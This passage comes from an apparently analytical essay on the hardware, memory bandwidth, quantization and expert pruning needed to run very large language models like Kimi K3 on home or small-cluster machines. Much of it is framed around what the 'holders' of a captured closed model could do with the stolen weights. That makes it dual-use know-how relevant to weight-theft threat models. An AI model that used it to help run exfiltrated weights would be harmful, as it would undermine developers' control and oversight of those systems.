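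But on software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which would equal 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two approaches into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the model can already do, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 could replace 7 million employees.

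For comparison, it divides the same hardware by 10^15 FLOP per second, a common estimate for the human brain, and gets only about 100,000 workers. Generating 10 tokens per second with K3 takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, one five-hundredth of the brain estimate. The definition of one copy varies between the estimates at least as much as the assumed amount of hardware does.

| Estimate | Compute | What counts as one copy | Number |
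|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 on its own cluster | About 2,300 H800s | 10 tokens per second | 900,000 |
| Karnofsky | 10^30 FLOP, spent over a year | 10^14 FLOP per second | Several hundred million |
| Amodei | A training cluster of about 2027 | 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions |
| Epoch AI, from tokens | OpenAI's inference hardware in 2025 | One person's daily work | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
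| Epoch AI, from the brain | The same | 10^15 FLOP per second | 100,000 |

### Why arithmetic overstates the number

A chip has to read a weight from memory before multiplying by it, and reading is slow compared with arithmetic. This matters little during training, because the chip uses each weight for many thousands of tokens after reading it once. When a single copy of the model generates text, the chip has to read all the active weights again for each token, so it spends most of its time waiting for those reads.

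Large operators avoid much of this by batching, or generating the next token for many requests together. In a simplified calculation, *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* finds that a batch of 100 requests might use 20 percent of a chip's arithmetic capacity, while a single request would use about 0.2 percent. Someone running a large model alone at a reasonable speed might therefore pay a thousand times as much as a large provider's customer.

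Batching also has a limit, because each request's record of the text so far takes up memory. The 2,300 chips in the K2 example have 80 gigabytes each. Split among 900,000 copies, their combined memory is about 200 megabytes per copy, and some of that must hold the weights. Copies doing long tasks would need far more memory, so the cluster could run fewer of them.

For a large operator, the loss in efficiency seems to be moderate. Epoch AI assumes that companies get 5 to 30 percent of their chips' peak speed when serving models, while Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for training. Even if serving were a fifth as efficient as training, K2's cluster could run 180,000 copies, and the hardware reported for Astra could run about a million copies of a K3-sized model at 100 tokens per second. Long tasks could lower these numbers, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because memory bandwidth usually limits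 generation speed when the model has a lot of earlier text to process.

Newer chips may relieve the problem somewhat. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed had doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took about four, so memory fell further behind. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that rates chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

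### Both sides get the same discount

A captured model is worth having because running a model takes far less computation than training it. The graphics card that would need 950 years for K2's first training stage would use a fiftieth of its arithmetic capacity to run one copy of the larger K3 at 10 tokens per second. A small group could never have trained either model, but it has more than enough arithmetic capacity to run one, if it can also meet the memory requirements.

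Each copy also takes just as little compute to run for whoever holds the training cluster. If arithmetic were the only limit, the card could run 48 copies of K3 at that speed and the 100,000 chips could run 48 million, a ratio of one million that matches the ratio of their computing power. A large gap between training and inference compute therefore helps the card's holders run a first copy, but it doesn't increase their share of all the copies.

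Memory puts people with scattered home computers at a further disadvantage. The cluster's owner has enough work to fill large batches and enough fast memory to hold them. People with home computers have neither, so much more of their computing capacity goes unused while their processors wait for data.

The owner's advantage also grows with each new data center. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the time the original took. Such a site could run about 70 times as many copies of GPT-4 as the cluster that trained it, if memory limits left the same share of arithmetic capacity unused at both.

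More efficient models wouldn't change the balance much either, because halving the arithmetic a model needs lets both sides run twice as many copies. The exception is a model that shrinks enough to fit on machines that couldn't hold it before. The data center gains little from that, but people with ordinary computers may go from running no copies to running many.

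## What one running copy needs from a machine

Suppose the holders ask a copy of K3 to find a bug in a software project. The prompt contains 100,000 tokens of code, and the answer, including K3's reasoning, is 2,000 tokens long. The time the machine takes to process the code depends mainly on how much arithmetic it can do per second. The time it takes to write the answer depends mainly on its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can move from memory to its processor.

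### The two stages of a request

During prompt processing, software splits the prompt into chunks and sends all the tokens in a chunk through the layers together. The processor reads each block of weights once per chunk and uses it for every token that needs it. In a 4,000-token chunk, all 4,000 tokens use the always-used weights, while the average expert handles about 71 tokens, because each token goes to only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer. The processor does so much arithmetic for each read that it seldom waits for memory.

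During generation, the processor must reread the active weights for every token because its built-in memory holds only a tiny part of the model.

Apple's M3 Ultra, a chip in the Mac Studio desktop computer, can do 26 trillion FLOP per second and move 819 gigabytes per second, according to Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*. That is about 32 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating text for one user takes two FLOP for each weight read, or four per byte if weights are stored in half a byte each, so the chip would leave about seven-eighths of its arithmetic capacity idle.

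Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, has the opposite strengths, with 100 trillion FLOP per second but only 273 gigabytes per second. EXO Labs, which makes software for linking home computers, had a Spark process the prompt and a Mac Studio generate the answer. Willison reports that this gave a 2.8-fold speedup with a small model. A study that Lockwood quotes found that GPUs' power use also differed between the stages, spiking during prompt processing at the start of each request, then settling at a lower level during generation.

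### What has to fit in memory

A running copy needs room for three things:

memory needed = weights + stored context + working space

The weights take up by far the most space. K3's are 1.56 terabytes in the files Moonshot AI released and 982 gigabytes in a compressed version for SQLite Cloud's *WARP* (2026), a program that runs the model on a laptop.

The stored context is the model's record of the text so far. In the usual design, each layer calculates keys and values for every token. When the model processes the last word of "The bridge is closed because of the", it compares that word with the keys of the earlier ones. If "bridge" and "closed" match well, their values count for more in the result. Keys and values stay the same when later tokens arrive, so software calculates them once and stores them in the KV cache. Without the cache, the machine would have to reprocess the whole text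 for every new token.

A KV cache can be very large. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer calculates that a conventional layer with K3's dimensions would store 49,152 bytes per token. With 93 such layers, the cache for 100,000 tokens of code would take up about 457 gigabytes.

K3 needs about 3 gigabytes for the same text. Only 24 of its layers store a record of every token, compressed to 1,152 bytes per token in each layer. The other 69 store a summary of fixed size, which they overwrite as each token arrives. These summaries take up about 230 megabytes for a text of any length, or roughly twice that in software that stores them at higher precision. At K3's limit of about a million tokens, the stored context takes up only 29 gigabytes, so nearly all the memory for a single copy goes to weights. Further copies on the same machine could share those weights, but each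 would need its own context.

The working space holds the values passing through the layers. It grows with the size of the chunks, so a machine short of memory may have to process its prompts in smaller chunks, which is slower. Software can also waste memory. Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, ran four small models on a MacBook and on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer. The MacBook needed only a little more memory than the size of each model's file. The Jetson needed about twice the file size because the software made a separate copy for the GPU, which would be impractical with a model as large as K3.

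### Total and active parameters

Whether K3 fits on a machine depends on its total parameters, because the next token may need any of the experts. A 2,000-token answer would use the average expert about 36 times, so the holders could not safely leave out a large part of the model.

The active parameters decide the speed, because only they have to travel from memory to the processor for each token. This sets a ceiling on generation:

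maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Alfarizy and colleagues tested how well this holds for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion of them for each token. On the MacBook, it generated 115 tokens per second, compared with 127 for a conventional model with 1 billion parameters and 60 for one with 2 billion. OLMoE was therefore about as fast as expected for a model that uses 1.3 billion parameters per token, but it took up more than four times as much memory as the 1-billion-parameter model.

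On the Jetson, OLMoE ran 31 percent slower than the 1-billion-parameter model, and the researchers conclude that the resources needed to run a model on such devices scale with its total parameters. That is right for memory but too strong for speed, because OLMoE was still about one and a half times as fast as the 2-billion-parameter model, which has less than a third as many total parameters.

SQLite Cloud tested this more directly with K3 by changing how many experts each token uses. Going from 16 to 8 halved the expert weights read per token and raised the speed from 0.59 to 0.89 tokens per second, while the file stayed the same size. With 4 experts, the model was faster still but soon stopped following the prompt.

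### The speed limit for K3

The compressed K3 has about 27 gigabytes of weights that every token uses, such as those for attention, which is the comparison of tokens with earlier ones. Each token also needs about 17 gigabytes of expert weights, for a total of 44 gigabytes. Memory that moves 819 gigabytes per second could deliver this at most 19 times per second, so one copy could generate at most about 19 tokens per second. (The ceiling is closer to 17 if these are binary gigabytes, which are 7 percent larger, as the dimensions of the experts suggest.)

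A single M3 Ultra Mac Studio couldn't reach that speed, because even the version with 512 gigabytes of memory holds only about half of the compressed model. Two linked machines could hold all of it, but if each held half the layers, they would take turns on every token, and the ceiling would still be 19.

Ordinary desktop memory is much slower. Two channels of common DDR5 memory move about 90 gigabytes per second, enough for at most 2 tokens per second, and the fastest modules might raise this limit to 3 or 4. Desktop computers also rarely have room for more than 256 gigabytes of memory, so most of the experts would have to stay on a drive.

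With a drive, the time per token has two parts:

time per token = 27 GB ÷ memory bandwidth + 17 GB ÷ drive speed

SQLite Cloud's test laptop, a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory, reads from its internal solid-state drive at 12.78 gigabytes per second. Reading the experts takes 1.3 seconds per token, which would limit the speed to about 0.75 tokens per second even if everything else took no time. On a desktop with the same drive, reading the other 27 gigabytes from memory would add 0.3 seconds and lower the limit to about 0.6 tokens per second. Keeping recently used experts in spare memory avoids some of the reading, and reading ahead can hide some of the delay, but WARP still reaches only about 0.6 tokens per second on the laptop. The drive also has to be a fast internal one. An external drive that SQLite Cloud tested over USB delivered 0.94 gigabytes per second, so reading the experts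 for one token would take 18 seconds.

A data-center accelerator such as Nvidia's B300 moves about 8,000 gigabytes per second, which sets a ceiling of roughly 180 tokens per second. One B300 doesn't have enough memory to hold K3. The model barely fits on a server with eight, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the launch guide from vLLM, a widely used program that runs models on servers.

### Why half the active parameters is the wrong figure

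To run the released version of K3, a machine must read about 137 gigabytes for each token. That is more than the 52 gigabytes it would read if all 104 billion active parameters were stored at half a byte each, as most of K3's weights are.

Only the experts that the router chooses from are stored at 4 bits per weight. Moonshot AI's configuration file leaves the attention weights, the shared experts, the one layer without experts and the final scoring step at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. Each token uses 16 of the 4-bit experts in each of 92 layers. At 33 million weights per expert, that is about 49 billion weights, which take up 26 gigabytes with their scaling factors. The other roughly 55 billion active weights take up about 111 gigabytes at two bytes each.

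The figure of 52 gigabytes can't be right. The attention weights alone take up about 72 gigabytes, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), an engineering account of another program for running models on servers.

The experts make up nearly all of the file but less than a fifth of what the machine reads for each token. Compressing only the experts would make K3 easier to store but barely any faster to run from memory. Most of the compressed version's speed gain comes from shrinking the other weights from about 111 gigabytes to 27.

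WARP's developers also underestimated these weights at first. Tests on a smaller model led them to expect 1 to 1.5 tokens per second, according to Bambini's *The WASTE inference engine*, which uses the program's earlier name. The first release reached about 0.3, partly because the always-used weights left less memory for caching experts.

The table gives the ceiling in tokens per second if all the weights for a token came from the same place.

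| Source of the weights | Gigabytes per second | Compressed K3 (44 GB per token) | Released K3 (137 GB per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop's internal drive | 12.78 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Common desktop memory | 90 | 2 | 0.7 |
| DGX Spark | 273 | 6 | 2 |
| M3 Ultra | 819 | 19 | 6 |
| One B300 accelerator | 8,000 | 180 | 58 |

Long texts lower these speeds because the machine also has to read the stored context for each new token. This adds only 3 gigabytes per new token at a context of 100,000 tokens, but 29 gigabytes at a million, which would reduce the M3 Ultra's ceiling for the compressed model from 19 tokens per second to about 11.

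The formula is most accurate for slow machines, where reading takes most of the time. Sixteen of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, which have about the same memory bandwidth as the B300, could in theory read the released K3's active weights more than 900 times per second, but vLLM measured 118 tokens per second for one user. At these speeds, the delays come from starting hundreds of small calculations and exchanging results between chips after each layer. LMSYS raised its own single-user speed from 44 to 113 tokens per second, largely by combining such steps.

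### Long prompts on slow machines

At 208 billion FLOP per token, the 100,000 tokens of code take about 2 × 10^16 FLOP to process. An M3 Ultra running at its full 26 trillion FLOP per second would need 13 minutes. Comparing each token with all the earlier ones adds roughly another third to the arithmetic at this length, so the wait before the first word would be closer to 18 minutes. The machine could then write the 2,000-token answer in less than two minutes.

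A DGX Spark would take three and a half minutes without those comparisons. An Nvidia H100, which codepointer puts at 990 trillion FLOP per second, would take 21 seconds if it could hold the model.

Real machines are slower than this. In *M3 Ultra Mac Studio 512GB prompt and write speeds for Deepseek V3*, SomeOddCodeGuy (2025) recorded 210 seconds for a prompt of 12,700 tokens, or about 59 tokens per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so the chip was doing about 4.4 trillion useful FLOP per second, a sixth of its maximum. At the same efficiency, K3 would need about 80 minutes to process the code. The test dates from April 2025, just after a software update had made prompt processing much faster, so current software may well do better.

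When the experts are stored on a drive, processing a prompt can take days. An early version of WARP processed 0.47 prompt tokens per second, according to a review on Moonshot AI's discussion page for K3, so 100,000 tokens would have taken two and a half days. But it handled at most 64 tokens at a time, and each chunk needed a large share of the experts. Reading the entire compressed model from the laptop's drive takes about 77 seconds, so with chunks of 4,000 tokens the drive could supply the experts fast enough to process roughly 50 tokens per second. At that speed, the laptop's processor would probably be the limit.

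These delays matter most for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. After each step, such as a search or a test of the program, the software sends the model the whole conversation again with the new result added. If the M3 Ultra processed all 100,000 tokens at each of 30 steps, it would spend more than six hours processing the same code repeatedly.

Software can avoid most of this by keeping the stored context between steps. If a step adds 500 tokens to the end, the M3 Ultra can process them in about four seconds. Moonshot says in its launch announcement that its servers take more than 90 percent of the input for coding work from stored context. At 90 percent, the six hours would shrink to about 40 minutes.

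However, software can reuse the context only up to the first change. If the agent edits a file near the beginning of the prompt, the machine has to reprocess everything after the edit. K3's fixed-size summaries make this harder because they can't be wound back to an earlier point. vLLM therefore saves copies of them at the end of each prompt and, if the user wants, at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. If a 100,000-token prompt changed at token 60,000, the machine would have to return to the copy at 32,000 and process the remaining 68,000 tokens, which would take an M3 Ultra at least nine minutes. The holders could save a lot of time by putting material that rarely changes first and giving the agent only the files it needs.

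### Speculative decoding

During generation, most of the processor's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Speculative decoding uses some of that idle capacity to produce several tokens for each pass through the large model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together, as it would process a short prompt.

For "The bridge is closed because of the", the small model might draft "flood and will reopen". K3 then calculates its own scores at every position. If its choices would have been "flood", "and", "will" and "remain", the software keeps the first three words and replaces "reopen" with "remain". One pass has produced four tokens. Anything drafted after a rejected token is thrown away, because it followed from a word that is no longer there. The output is as good as K3's normal output, since K3's scores decide which tokens stay. (When software picks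 tokens partly at random, it uses an acceptance rule that preserves K3's probabilities.)

The gain from drafting depends on how predictable the text is. With a draft model that proposes seven tokens at a time, vLLM got about 4.7 tokens per pass for code and 2.6 for creative writing. On its sixteen GPUs, drafting raised the speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. LMSYS, using its own draft model, raised it from about 113 to 423. LMSYS says that checking extra tokens adds almost no time for a single user, but on a busy server the checks compete with other people's requests.

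On a home machine, checking drafted tokens takes extra time even for one user, because each token may need different experts. A pass that checks seven drafted tokens processes eight positions. If the choice of experts at each position were independent, the pass would need about 120 different experts in each layer, compared with 16 for a single token. The machine would then read about 155 gigabytes of the compressed K3 per pass instead of 44. On an M3 Ultra, the ceiling would rise from 19 to 25 tokens per second for code but fall to 14 for creative writing.

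The real result should be better than this, because neighboring tokens share some experts. WARP's developers say on Moonshot AI's discussion page that processing a prompt's 16 tokens together instead of one by one cut expert reads by a factor of 2.35. If drafts saved as much, the ceilings would be about 45 for code and 25 for creative writing. Shorter drafts would also reduce the reading, but each pass would produce fewer tokens.

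Drafting helps least when the experts are on a drive, because the extra reads come from the slowest part of the machine. If the tokens shared no experts, even predictable code would take about 2.1 seconds per token on the laptop, compared with 1.3 without drafting. If they shared experts as much as the tokens in the 16-token prompt did, it would take just under a second per token. WARP's developers also expect only a small benefit.

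The holders would also need a suitable draft model. Moonshot's release of K3 doesn't have one built in, so Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, trained one and published it. Holders who had copied only the main weights of a closed model would probably have to train their own.

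## Making the weights smaller

The released K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, and few machines outside data centers have that much memory. People with a copy can store each weight in fewer bits (quantization), leave out some of the experts, or train a smaller model to imitate K3. Quantization is by far the most common approach.

### Rounding a block of weights

Quantization replaces exact weights with nearby values from a short list. The software divides the weights into small blocks. In each block, it finds the weight furthest from zero and divides its size by 7 to get the block's scale. It then divides every weight in the block by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number from −7 to 7. These 15 possible values fit in four bits, which can represent 16. When the model runs, the software multiplies each stored number by the scale to rebuild an approximate weight. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model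 Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes this version, which follows the one Moonshot AI used for an earlier Kimi model.

For example, if the weight furthest from zero in a block of eight is −0.70, the scale is 0.10. A weight of 0.42 becomes 4.2, rounds to 4 and comes back as 0.40. A weight of 0.04 becomes 0.4, rounds to 0 and comes back as 0.

Two bits can represent only four values. If the software spaces them evenly between −0.70 and 0.70, every weight has to become −0.70, −0.23, 0.23 or 0.70.

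| Original weight | Stored 4-bit number | Rebuilt from 4 bits | Rebuilt from 2 bits, even spacing | Rebuilt from 2 bits, chosen values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| −0.13 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| 0.28 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
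| 0.16 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Average error | | 0.024 | 0.105 | 0.058 |

If the allowed weight values are evenly spaced, going from 4 bits to 2 makes the average rounding error more than four times as large. The model can tolerate some of this error because it adds up thousands of products at a time, so errors from weights rounded up partly cancel those from weights rounded down.

The scale takes up space too. A 16-bit scale shared by eight weights would add two bits per weight, so real formats share each scale among more weights. K3's format, MXFP4, uses one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight. Its 4-bit values are unevenly spaced, with more of them near zero, where most weights lie.

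### Losing less to rounding

The last column of the table uses a codebook, a list of values chosen to suit the weights. The codebook nearly halves the error at the same two bits per weight, but the machine also has to store the list. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with a nominal two bits per weight, but each expert had its own codebook, which brought the true size to 7.23 bits per weight.

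More elaborate codes calculate the values instead of storing them. Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, notes that the best of these, called trellis codes, have an average squared error of 0.069 at 2 bits when the weights follow a bell curve. The theoretical minimum is 0.063, so better codes can reduce the error only slightly, and larger gains have to come from making the errors less harmful.

GPTQ, a widely used method, adjusts later weights to make up for rounding errors in earlier ones. Suppose the weights 0.16 and 0.07 multiply two inputs that tend to rise and fall together. Rounding 0.16 to 0.2 makes it 0.04 too high, so GPTQ subtracts 0.04 from the second weight before rounding it. The second weight is then 0.03, which rounds to 0.0 instead of 0.1. If both inputs are 1, the correct sum is 0.23. Rounding the weights separately gives 0.3, while GPTQ gives 0.2. To find out which inputs move together,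 the software first runs sample text through the model, a step called calibration.

Another common method, AWQ, reduces the rounding error for weights that multiply large inputs. If a weight of 0.16 is usually multiplied by an input of 10, rounding it to 0.2 changes the result by 0.4. AWQ might double the weight to 0.32 before rounding and halve the input to compensate. The weight then rounds to 0.3, the product is 1.5 instead of 1.6, and the error falls to 0.1.

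The software can also give different parts of the model different numbers of bits. qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a set of compressed K3 files, stores most of the expert weights at about 1.6 bits each, but keeps the attention weights at about 4 and the shared experts at about 5. It doesn't compress the router, because an error there would send tokens to the wrong experts. The experts make up 92.7 percent of the full file, so keeping the other parts at higher precision adds little to the total size. In *Dynamic Expert Quantization for Scalable Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the precision of individual experts while the model was running, keeping the ones used most at more bits. An 80-billion-parameter model averaged 77.6 percent on their tests this way, compared with 73.1 percent for fixed precision in about the same memory.

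All these methods depend on the calibration text. When Kim adjusted a 2-bit model using only records of coding work, it scored 77.3 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. Adding general text raised this to 86.0 percent, while the uncompressed model scored 97.7. Kim also found that cutting rarely used tokens to 1 bit helped on most text but hurt performance in other languages. Holders who calibrate a captured model on one kind of work may make it worse at another without noticing.

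### K3 has already had the cheapest reduction

At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for training, K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot's release is 1.56 terabytes, less than a third of that, because it stores the experts at 4 bits. The release therefore already includes the saving that much of the advice about running models at home assumes the reader can make, by shrinking a 16-bit file to a quarter of its size with hardly any loss.

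The rounding also reduced K3's accuracy less than rounding a finished model would have, because Moonshot AI trained K3 with the rounding in place from the fine-tuning stage onward. During such training, the software keeps precise weights but rounds them temporarily for every forward pass, so the loss includes the effect of rounding. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so a gradient calculated through the rounding step in the backward pass would be zero and the weight would never change. The software therefore calculates the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there and applies the correction to the precise weight. Over many steps, the weights settle at values that work well after rounding.

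LMSYS reproduced the method with Kimi K2 Thinking and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The models' scores on a mathematics test during training closely followed those of versions that ran at 16 bits. When LMSYS ran a model at 4 bits without training it for rounding, the mismatch between training and use grew as training went on. A model trained for 4 bits also had a larger mismatch when it ran at 16 bits than at 4, because its weights had adapted to rounding errors that were no longer there.

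Kimi K2 Thinking also came out with 4-bit weights. It takes up about 0.6 terabytes, compared with 1 terabyte for the earlier K2 Instruct, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*. Anthropic and OpenAI don't say how many bits their models use per weight. If a captured model had 16-bit weights, its holders could reduce them to 4 bits themselves.

### Compressing K3 below 4 bits

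The company Unsloth makes and distributes compressed versions of popular models. Unsloth's *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally* gives two main measures of what K3 loses when Unsloth compresses it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. The full K3 has a perplexity of 1.46, which corresponds to a typical probability of 69 percent. That probability falls to 58 percent in the 861-gigabyte version and 39 percent in the 594-gigabyte version.

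Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the compressed model and the full model rank the same token first. Unsloth calls it accuracy, but it doesn't measure whether either model is right.

| File size (GB) | Bits per weight, overall | Perplexity | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 (full) | 4.5 | 1.46 | 100% by definition |
| 861 | 2.5 | 1.74 | 90.4% |
| 711 | 2.0 | 2.13 | 84.1% |
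| 649 | 1.9 | 2.36 | 81.2% |
| 594 | 1.7 | 2.58 | 78.9% |

The first 700 gigabytes of savings reduce agreement with the full model by about 10 percentage points, and the next 267 reduce it by more than 11. In a 2,000-token answer, the 861-gigabyte version would rank a different token first at about 190 positions and the 594-gigabyte version at about 420. Many of these differences are harmless. For example, after "The bridge is closed because of the", the full model might rank "flood" slightly above "storm", and the compressed one might do the opposite. But in a calculation or a line of code, a single different token can make the result wrong.

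Unsloth has an interest in making its files look good, but other publishers report broadly similar figures. AtomicChat's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* reports 78.7 percent agreement and a perplexity of 2.52 for its own 590-gigabyte version, but warns against comparing such numbers closely because each publisher uses different text. qtum tested Unsloth's 594-gigabyte file on Wikipedia text and measured a perplexity of 1.88, compared with 1.35 for the full model. That is a rise of 40 percent, compared with 77 percent in Unsloth's own figures. qtum's test covered only about 6,000 tokens, and the very low perplexities suggest that much of the text was in K3's training data.

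How the publisher compresses the model can matter more than the file's size. Unsloth reports that its own 711-gigabyte file had a perplexity of 2.13, while another publisher's 725-gigabyte version had a perplexity of 96. This kind of compression also seems to have a limit. qtum tried a format that uses just over 1 bit per weight, keeping little more than the weight's sign, and the resulting model was useless, with a perplexity of about 500,000.

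Anyone can download a compressed K3, but the holders of a captured closed model would have to compress it themselves, which is far easier than training a model. On a server with eight H100 GPUs and 2 terabytes of ordinary memory, qtum spent about 11 hours on calibration and less than three on rounding. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, another compressed version, needed no calibration text and took about 40 minutes to make on eight H200s. The holders would need such a machine only once, and could then copy the smaller file to any number of computers.

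### Do small errors build up?

Perplexity and agreement could both understate the damage from making the weights smaller. Those tests supply the correct text at each position, so a bad prediction doesn't affect the next one. In actual use, a model continues from its own output. If an agent misreads a file at step 10, it may spend the next 50 steps fixing the wrong thing.

Whether errors from compression build up over a long task depends largely on how many of them the agent can undo. According to Kim, an average task in DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, takes about 150 tool calls. If compression added a 1-in-200 chance at each call of a mistake that would ruin the task unless repaired, an agent that repaired none of them would get through all 150 calls only 47 percent of the time. Noticing and repairing nine out of ten would raise that to 93 percent.

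*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of several models on customer-service tasks. In the worst case, the share of calls in which the agent tried to use a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5 percent at 16 bits to 38.3 percent at 4 bits. Its final score fell only from 66.7 to 65.4 percent, because the test allows ten failed calls per task and the agent usually recovered. Counting only tasks completed with at most two failed calls widened the gap between the two versions to 16.7 points.

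Such errors increased significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task. The 4-bit model made almost no new kinds of mistake. It made the original's mistakes more often, and models that had rarely made them were mostly unaffected. This is reassuring for a strong model like K3, at least at 4 bits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 4-bit coding agents could keep their final accuracy while using tools differently and failing in different ways. Results outside laboratory-style tests look worse. A study by Dong and colleagues, summarized in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), found losses of 1 to 3 percent on tool use and planning but 10 to 15 percent on real-world applications.

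*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that below 4 bits, long reasoning suffers more than general knowledge in the Qwen3 and Phi-4 models. Compressed models also tend to write more before they answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found this especially at 3 bits, where longer reasoning often came with lower accuracy. Discouraging words that express hesitation reduced this kind of error by up to 35 percent. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), 2-bit models got stuck in loops and ran out of tokens more often. The effect was mild for a 32-billion-parameter model and much stronger for an 8-billion-parameter model. On slow machines, the extra tokens would use up some of the time that a smaller file saves.

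Reducing weights to 2 bits with simple methods can ruin a model. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three small models on tool-use tasks in Polish. The best model scored 0.716 at 3 bits and 0.045 at 2. Similarly, Liu, Gagnon and colleagues (2025), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation*, found that 2-bit GPTQ lowered the average score of the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B from 70.0 to 34.4 percent, which is not far from guessing on these multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests. With another 2-bit method, adding small correction tables for the most important expert raised Mixtral's average by about 8 points.

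Kim's test is the most useful for the holders because it covers long agent tasks at several sizes. The model tested, Qwen3.8-27B, has 27 billion parameters, and its uncompressed version solved 44 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved, relative to the uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 3.8 | 93% |
| Kim | 3.0 | 107% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.0 | 63% |
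| Unsloth | 2.85 | 72% |
| Kim | 2.5 | 105% |
| Unsloth | 2.5 | 54% |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 32% |
| Kim | 2.0 | 75% |

Short tests can be misleading. The GSQ-RCO version scored 96.9 percent on AIME, almost the same as the uncompressed model's 97.7, but solved only 63 percent as many of the long software tasks.

Kim avoided most of that loss, mainly by changing the calibration. The software used records of the full model working as an agent and counted errors only on tokens the model had written, ignoring the files and program output it had read. Kim gave each version one attempt per task, so the scores above 100 percent are probably luck. The other rows come from Unsloth's tests, which used different agent software. Kim was also testing his own method, so someone else needs to repeat the result. Still, it suggests that poor calibration causes much of the damage at 2.5 to 3 bits, and that this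 damage is avoidable.

How well K3 would perform after compression is less certain, because Unsloth, AtomicChat, qtum and QuantTrio publish no scores for their compressed K3 files on long tasks. The closest evidence comes from *GSQ* (2026), which tested a 2-bit version of K3's relative Kimi K2.5 on fairly short agent tasks. That version beat a similar-sized Unsloth version on all of them, but the researchers gave up on harder tests because the model ran too slowly.

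K3's size probably helps, since larger models have generally lost less performance when compressed. But Unsloth's 594-gigabyte version uses only 1.7 bits per weight, fewer than any version in Kim's table. A reasonable guess is that the 861-gigabyte version would do most short tasks about as well as the full model but fail noticeably more often on long ones. The 594-gigabyte version seems unlikely to handle long tasks well.

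The 594-gigabyte K3 also competes with GLM-5.2, an open model that would take up about 400 gigabytes at 4.25 bits per weight, or two-thirds as much. Moonshot AI reports that GLM-5.2 scores 46.2 on DeepSWE and the full K3 scores 67.5. The 594-gigabyte version would therefore have to keep more than 68 percent of the full K3's score to beat GLM-5.2. Unsloth's versions of Qwen at 2.5 bits and below didn't keep that much of the original model's score.

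### Removing experts

K3 uses some experts far more than others. qtum counted how often each expert was active during calibration. In one layer, the least used expert handled 52 tokens and the most used handled 57,948. Removing the least useful experts saves memory without changing the precision of the rest.

qtum scored each expert by how many tokens it received and how strong the values passing through it were. The software then removed the 64 lowest-scoring experts in each layer, leaving 832, along with the parts of the router that referred to them. This reduced a compressed version from 580 gigabytes to 540, just small enough for a computer with 512 binary gigabytes of memory, or about 550 ordinary ones. Perplexity rose from 1.919 to 1.963, which is within the margin of error.

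That margin was wide, though, so the test could easily have missed a rise of several percent. Beyond that test, qtum checked only a few answers in Chinese and some code. The calibration text was about 122,000 tokens long, roughly the length of one novel. An expert that is rarely active on such a short text could still matter for chemistry or Swahili. Chu and colleagues found that in one layer of the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, the lists of the ten most active experts for general text, for mathematics and for code had no members in common.

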